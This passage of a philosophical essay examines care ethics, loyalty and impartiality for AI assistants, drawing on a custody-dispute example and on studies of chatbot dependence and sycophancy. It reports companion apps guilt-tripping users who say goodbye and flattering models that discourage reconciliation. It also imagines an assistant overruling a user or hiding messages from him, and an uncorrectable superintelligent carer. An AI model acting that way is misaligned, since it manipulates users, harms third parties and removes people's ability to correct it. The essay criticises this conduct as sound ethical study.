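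Fang and colleagues report less encouraging results from a longer trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, during which participants sent more than 300,000 messages. Each of the nine groups used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The voices at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversation, talking about personal matters slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

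In every group, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so we cannot tell from it how they would have fared without one.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the cause in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In randomised trials with 3,532 people, they altered a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Participants became most attached when it did so moderately. Rousse would probably call this catering, because after a month participants showed signs of continuing to want the chatbot, but the researchers found no benefit to their psychological or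 social health.

These results are compatible, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over the following month. The same is true of a visit from a friend, but a friend will eventually want to go home and may introduce Viktor to other people.

Noddings would want a carer to notice whether the cared-for responds, but a company can also earn money from that response. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, such replies increased users' activity after they said goodbye by up to fourteen times. A developer who counted those extra messages as evidence of good care would reward the app for ignoring the user's goodbye. Training on users' approval can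 likewise encourage flattery.

### Who corrects a stronger carer?

Koehn held that people who receive care must be able to contest it. A baby can protest only by crying, but a grandmother may notice bruises, and a court can remove the child. Hinton's AI mother would be far more powerful than any grandmother or court. Other AI systems might restrain it, but those with the same training could easily share its faults. Regulators can refuse to approve a dangerous system only while people can still stop it.

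According to TechCentral.ie, Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". He means this to be reassuring, but if Joan had been stronger than Martin and wrong about what he needed, anyone in Martin's place would have been wise to fear a carer whom nobody could dismiss.

Christian is right that carers sometimes have to act against people's wishes. Suppose Viktor's assistant has good evidence that he is happier after seeing his sister. Most of us would not mind if it reminded him of this. If it accepts her lunch invitation in his name, it has overruled him about his own life, even if he enjoys himself. It could also keep showing him her invitations and hide other people's until he gives in, which would be worse because he would not know there was anything to object to.

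A superintelligent mother would fail Rousse's requirement of non-domination, however kind she was. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will and she has no effective check on him, even if he never uses that power. Human mothers have a similar power over their babies, but babies cannot run their own lives, and they grow up. Gopnik's good caregiver works towards the day when the child can do without her. In Hinton's picture, humans stay dependent on the AI, which may keep becoming more intelligent.

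Viktor might authorise some interference himself, for example by telling the assistant on a good day not to let him cancel lunches on a bad one. The assistant would then be acting against what he wants at the moment for the sake of what he wants to want, a distinction Rousse takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. This seems acceptable if Viktor can find out what the assistant is doing and withdraw his permission. Without his permission, the assistant is only guessing at his "higher" purposes. Even if he agrees later, that may not confirm the guess, since a very persuasive assistant could get him to agree to almost anything.

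Hinton could reply that if machines are going to be more powerful than we are whatever we do, a kind master is much better than an indifferent one. That is true, and it is a good reason to study how to make AI care about people. But it supports giving up our ability to correct these systems only if we are bound to lose that ability anyway, and Hinton himself still wants regulators to keep dangerous systems off the market.

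## Whom an AI system should favour when people's interests conflict

Viktor's assistant could help him without working against his sister, who only wanted him to come to lunch. But people also ask AI systems for help against someone else. Suppose Colin and Petra have separated, and Colin asks an AI assistant to help him win sole custody of their seven-year-old daughter, Josie. An assistant that cared about Colin as a devoted friend might help him treat Petra unjustly, while one that gave everyone's interests equal weight might fail Colin, who asked for its help.

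### Colin's statement

Colin gives the assistant two years of messages between him and Petra. Most are about dentists and school shoes, but four are furious, and in one of them Petra writes that she wishes she had never had a child. Colin wants a statement for the court that presents these four as typical. Neither parent has ever hurt Josie, who has told them both that she wants to spend half the week with each. The invented figures below show how good or bad two outcomes would be for the family.

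| Outcome | Colin | Petra | Josie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin has sole custody | 10 | −12 | −4 | −6 |
| Colin and Petra share custody | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

An assistant that applied the equal-weight rule would aim for shared custody. To prefer sole custody, it would have to give Colin's good more than about 4.3 times the weight of Petra's or Josie's. The rule would forbid the misleading statement, but also a truthful one that was likely to win Colin sole custody. The assistant might have to write him a weak statement and let him think it was a good one. It would also have to drop his case whenever the same computing time would do more good in malaria research. Nobody could rely on such an assistant, so an impartialist has good reason not to build one.

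He might recommend something more like a lawyer. Courts probably decide more fairly if each parent has an advocate and the judge favours neither. This two-level argument supports loyalty but also limits it. A lawyer may choose the evidence that helps her client, so she could show the court the four messages. But she must not say they are typical when she knows they are not, because a judge cannot decide fairly if the advocates mislead him.

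A care ethicist would want to know what Colin is afraid of. He may think Petra will move away and take Josie with her. The assistant could ask about this, mention that Josie wants to live with both of them, and point out that he and Petra will have to deal with each other for another eleven years. If he still wanted sole custody, the assistant would help him ask for it truthfully. On this approach, looking after Colin includes looking after his relationships with his daughter and her mother.

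| Colin asks for | Equal-weight rule | Unlimited loyalty to Colin | Care for Colin within his relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, truthful case for sole custody | No | Yes | Yes, after asking what he wants for Josie |
| A claim that the four messages are typical | No | Yes, if it will work | No |
| Ways to make Josie say she prefers him | No | Yes, if they will work | No |

Unlimited loyalty is unacceptable because it would allow Colin to manipulate a child. The lawyer's limited loyalty and the care ethicist's approach both permit the truthful statement and rule out the other two requests. They differ over whether the assistant should bring up Josie's wishes when Colin has not. It seems right to mention them once, but Colin asked for a statement, and an assistant that kept returning to the subject would be lecturing him.

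Attention to relationships can also do harm. If Petra had been hitting Josie, Colin would need help to protect Josie, and reminding him that he and Petra will be parents together for years would be terrible advice. Card's warning about valuing abusive relationships applies here. The assistant has only Colin's account to go on, and a violent man may describe himself as a worried father. It should be slow to recommend reconciliation or to treat what Colin says about Petra as fact.

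### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its general-purpose Claude models to behave. It distinguishes *principals*, on whose behalf Claude should act, from other people, whose interests still count. The principals are Anthropic, *operators* (businesses that build products with Claude) and users. Petra is not a principal in Colin's conversation. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect others.

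Anthropic also wants Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it in ways they would reject on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so relying on Claude for it may be fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. Anthropic is equally worried about paternalism, and wants Claude to avoid moralising to people who have not asked for ethical guidance.

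Anthropic's strict standards of honesty do not settle Colin's request, because they cover what Claude itself sincerely asserts, and Claude may write a one-sided essay for somebody without lying. Whether it should help Colin mislead a court is a question about harm. Anthropic asks Claude to consider, among other things, how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, and how vulnerable the people affected are. Josie could lose much of her childhood with her mother, so Claude should presumably refuse to call the messages typical and offer to write a truthful statement instead. But Anthropic leaves this to Claude's judgement, and does not say how much Petra's interests count against Colin's.

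This preference for judgement over rules has something in common with care ethics. Anthropic fears that a model trained to recommend professional help every time might come to care more about covering itself than about "meeting the needs of the person in front of me", language similar to Noddings's. But Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, which rule out actions in advance, much as Balogh's veto does.

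OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the document's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. Care extends to everyone the model's work affects, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.

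Clubic describes several of OpenAI's examples. In one, a user wants an invitation to a birthday outing for Leo, a friend who has recently stopped drinking. ChatGPT should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning Leo's sobriety. In another, a user tells ChatGPT to use any means necessary to get a $150 flight-change fee waived. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, and ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, so it has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. By the same reasoning, it should not mislead a court for Colin, although it is easier to rule out the model's own false claim to an airline than a slanted document that Colin will sign.

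OpenAI wants its models to help people reflect without deciding for them. If Colin wrote Petra a vicious email at midnight, ChatGPT could point out that he might regret it, but should not treat that prediction as his decision not to send it. In a related example, a user who has told ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse asks for a chocolate pudding. ChatGPT checks with him and orders it if he confirms. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. His point is stronger where someone else would suffer. If Colin had asked the assistant on a calm day not to let him write to Petra at night, a single confirmation would still let him send her the email.

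Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. The invented death is one such example, since hardly anyone would defend it. He regrets that OpenAI cut back a passage on loving humanity as though it were a matter of style. OpenAI also moved control of side effects to a level where users can override it. This may change little in practice, but side effects often fall on people like Petra, who are not there to object.

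In December 2025, OpenAI decided to put safety above its other aims for users aged 13 to 17. Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness* reports that ChatGPT must encourage these users to turn to trusted adults and offline relationships, and not present itself as a substitute.

Both companies therefore intend their models to work for the user, within limits set by other people's interests. But OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

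### When both parents use the same assistant

Petra may well ask the same assistant for help. A human lawyer who already represented Colin would have to turn her away. A company with millions of users cannot do this, so its model may write both parents' statements on the same afternoon.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the court must choose one parent and that each parent's statement is either measured or aggressive. The table gives Colin's chance of winning.

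| | Petra's is measured | Petra's is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Colin's is measured | 50% | 30% |
| Colin's is aggressive | 70% | 50% |

Winning is worth 20 units to either parent. A parent who makes an aggressive statement loses 1 unit because of the bitterness that follows, and Josie loses 3. Whatever Petra does, an aggressive statement raises Colin's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 4 units to him, so he gains 3 overall. An assistant that considered only Colin would therefore write one, and an assistant that considered only Petra would do the same in her conversation. Each parent would then have an even chance of winning, but both would be 1 unit worse off than if they had made measured statements, and Josie would be 6 units worse off. Across 500 such couples, the parents would lose 1,000 units and their children 3,000.

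An assistant that is loyal to each user separately can therefore harm its users as a group. This gives even a company that cares only about its own customers a reason to restrain its assistant. A friend who helps Colin has no such reason, because she is not also helping Petra. But if Petra goes to a rival company with a more aggressive assistant, Colin's restrained one leaves him with a 30 per cent chance. Companies would then be under pressure to make their assistants more aggressive. To prevent this, courts would need a rule that binds everybody, such as a requirement to file the complete exchange of messages.

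Anthropic encourages Claude to think of its answers as policies, by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message. Among 1,000 parents who ask for help against a former partner, some want to protect a child and a few are dangerous themselves. The assistant usually cannot tell them apart. It can explain to all of them how to keep a record of injuries and contact a child protection agency, since this helps the first group a great deal and the second very little. It should not help any of them find a partner who has moved to a secret address. The exercise seems to work well for such requests, though it conflicts with Noddings's advice to receive each person as an individual, since an honest parent may get a more limited answer because of what others might do with it.

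### Do the arguments for human partiality carry over?

Held thinks that a daughter owes her father honour because of their particular history. An AI assistant has no history with someone who opened an account this morning. After two years of conversations with a user named Colin, it may have a detailed record of his life, and he may feel that it knows him. But Colin has not looked after the assistant or given anything up for it, as the father did for his daughter. If anyone owes Colin something, it is more likely the company, because he has paid it fees and trusted it.

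Railton's John gave a different reason for helping his wife, which was that he knew her needs better than anyone else did. This reason applies partly to the assistant. It may know a great deal about Colin and can use that knowledge to serve him well, but everything it knows about Petra comes from Colin, who is quarrelling with her. Its detailed knowledge of Colin is a good reason to help him with his letters, but not to trust his view of the dispute.

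Much human partiality also depends on scarcity, since a person like Nadia has limited time. A model can talk to Colin and Petra at the same time without neglecting either. But computing power is limited too, and a company may give better service to those who pay more. If Colin can afford a much better assistant than Petra, the case for loyal advocates weakens, because it depends on both parents having one.

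Philosophers also defend partiality on the grounds that people have their own lives to lead. Miriam is permitted to stay with Daniel partly because a mother who had to be available to everyone would hardly have a life with her son. If current AI systems have no lives of their own, this argument does not permit them to favour anyone. If they do have interests, it might permit them to favour those interests, but it would not follow that they should favour Colin.

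The argument from trust holds up best. People tell doctors and lawyers things they would hide if the doctor or lawyer might use them on someone else's behalf. Colin will not admit that he shouted at Josie last week if he suspects that the assistant will tell Petra, and without that admission it cannot give him good advice. The same is true of Petra, so the assistant should keep both parents' confidences. The partiality that carries over to an AI assistant is therefore mainly the kind that goes with a role, and anyone who opens an account has an equal claim to it. It is not much like a friend's partiality, which would lose its point if she offered it to everyone on the same terms.

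A human adviser's prejudices affect only the people she advises, but a model that gives mothers' accounts slightly more weight than fathers' will make the same mistake in thousands of families, and nobody in any one family will see the pattern. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's errors can be duplicated across conversations. Friedman's method of looking for particular biases suits this problem well. Developers could give a model each parent's account of the same dispute separately, then swap the parents' sexes and compare the advice. A machine's partiality is easier to examine than a person's in this respect, because a family cannot rerun its own quarrel with the sexes reversed.

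### Flattery and the willingness to make up

The assistant could harm Colin's relationship with Petra just by agreeing with him. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it tells users what they want to hear, and Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), studied how this affects people in a conflict. They first compared eleven AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

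They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI model's response to it. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both experiments, participants who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right, and were significantly less willing to try to repair the conflict, than those who received non-sycophantic responses.

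Cheng and colleagues examined the models' responses for a possible cause. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or raise their point of view. This analysis was exploratory, so it only suggests an explanation, but the result is what Blum's account of moral perception would lead us to expect. Colin would find it hard to consider what the separation is like for Petra if the conversation no longer mentions her.

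The researchers measured what people said they would do, and some people who intend to apologise never do. Not every conflict is worth repairing, either. A woman who has just left a violent husband may be right to feel sure of herself and to stay away. The experiments also compared two kinds of AI response, so they did not test whether people would do better to talk to a friend, who may be just as quick to take their side. Still, random assignment gives good evidence that the flattery itself changed people's intentions.

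Participants in both experiments rated the flattering model's responses as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. This is a problem for Noddings and Tronto, who both treat the recipient's response as essential to care. Colin would respond warmly to flattery, so his response would not reveal that anything was wrong. Petra is best placed to correct the assistant, but she is not in the conversation. Care ethicists can address this by considering how people respond over a longer time and by including the responses of those the user lives with, but the user's own gratitude then counts for much less.

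Care ethicists can clearly explain why flattery is bad for Colin himself. Held says that a carer and the person she cares for share an interest in how both of them fare. If being Josie's father is more fundamental to Colin than being a party to a lawsuit, then a lasting feud with her mother harms his own interests, even if he wins and never regrets it. An assistant whose flattery left him delighted with himself but estranged from Josie's mother would therefore have failed to look after him.

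An impartialist can reach much the same verdict by counting the years of misery a feud would bring to three people. The impartialist might explain Colin's loss by its effect on his wellbeing, whereas Held would say that the relationship has value of its own. In practice, both would agree that developers should not measure success by Colin's satisfaction at the end of a conversation.

### AI that belongs to a community

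Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green, who works on AI ethics at Oxford, would avoid the choice between Colin and Petra by changing whom the system serves. They propose AI systems bound to particular communities. Their "6-Pack of Care" turns Tronto's phases of care into requirements for designers and adds solidarity and symbiosis. They compare each system to a *kami*, a local spirit in Japanese Shinto that looks after one place or purpose and does not try to expand beyond it.

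A town's family court might run such a system for separated parents. The system would have to notice what each member of the family needed, do its work competently, and change when the people it served complained. Somebody would have to be answerable for its mistakes. Petra, Colin and Josie would all count equally as members, which is an advantage over an assistant that hears from one parent at a time.

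An AI system that belongs to one community leaves out people elsewhere. If Petra moves to another town, she may have to argue with a system that belongs to Colin's neighbours. A system that serves one town could also help it win a hospital that a poorer town needs more, which would be cronyism on a larger scale. Members of the community may fare badly too. If most people in the town believe that children belong with their mothers, Colin might get a fairer hearing from strangers. A community's AI therefore needs limits set from outside the community, including an equal hearing for every member, a right of appeal to someone outside, and a ban on harming other towns. Tang and Green's emphasis on solidarity lends some support to such limits, but solidarity within a group does not by itself protect outsiders.

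### The relationship as the unit

In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) start from the relationship between a person and an AI system. They compare seven frameworks for governing AI and argue that all of them treat these relationships as the use of a tool. One of their examples is the companion app Replika, which Italian regulators banned in 2023 after users reported emotional dependence and grief. A later study found that the company's changes to the companion's personality had harmed users' mental health. Users felt that somebody they were close to had changed overnight, though someone who thought of Replika only as a product might call the change a software update.

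Pasandi and Pasandi's framework, Relate, has four principles, which are relational primacy, capability assessment, graduated standing and ecological accountability. Its main purpose is to guide decisions about what moral consideration an AI system should receive when nobody can establish whether it is conscious. They do not claim that current systems are conscious. They also propose *relational impact assessments*, which would examine the relationships a system creates with its users.

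Relate was not designed to settle disputes between users and other people, and an assessment of Colin's relationship with his chatbot could easily miss Petra and Josie. Assessors could include them by asking which human relationships the chatbot strengthens and which it displaces. This would fit the experiments on flattery, where the model's flattery damaged a relationship that the model was not part of.

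A further risk of graduated standing is that, if an AI system's moral standing depended on the relationships it could form, a company might raise its product's standing by making people more attached to it. Colin's attachment to his assistant might then carry some weight against the claims of his daughter, Josie. The framework needs a limit to prevent this, and the obvious one is the impartial principle that a child's claims, including her right to protection, do not depend on how attached anyone is to her.

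### A legal duty of loyalty

Lawmakers could instead require companies to be loyal to the people who use their systems. The American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed such a duty in 2021, mainly for companies that hold people's personal data. The duty would bar these companies from handling data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

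This duty concerns conflicts between Colin and the *company*. Suppose a firm offers a divorce assistant for a monthly fee. It earns more the longer the dispute lasts, so it might tell the model to discourage compromise. A duty of loyalty would forbid this. Anthropic already says that operators may restrict how Claude helps users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. A law would let Colin sue a company that broke such a promise, whereas at present he mostly has to trust the company.

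In 2019 Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Jack Balkin's proposal to treat online companies as trustees of their users' information. They pointed out that directors already owe loyalty to their shareholders, who may profit from what harms users. A duty to users would therefore have to take priority where the two conflict. This seems a reason to write the law carefully rather than abandon it, since law firms and medical practices also have to make money.

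Requiring an AI system to put its user's interests before the company's is much easier to defend than requiring it to put them before those of a third party such as Petra, and a law could do the first without the second. The usual model for such a law, a lawyer's duty to her client, already makes this distinction. A lawyer must not exploit her client, but her loyalty to him does not allow her to deceive the court. An AI company's duty would need similar exceptions for deception and serious harm to other people, and these exceptions would have to protect everyone equally, whether or not they are customers.

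Josie has the weakest position under a duty of loyalty. She is not a customer, and her parents, who are, may both sincerely believe they speak for her. Some courts can appoint someone to represent a child separately from her parents. An AI system might help that person read two years of messages, but neither parent should be able to give the system instructions.
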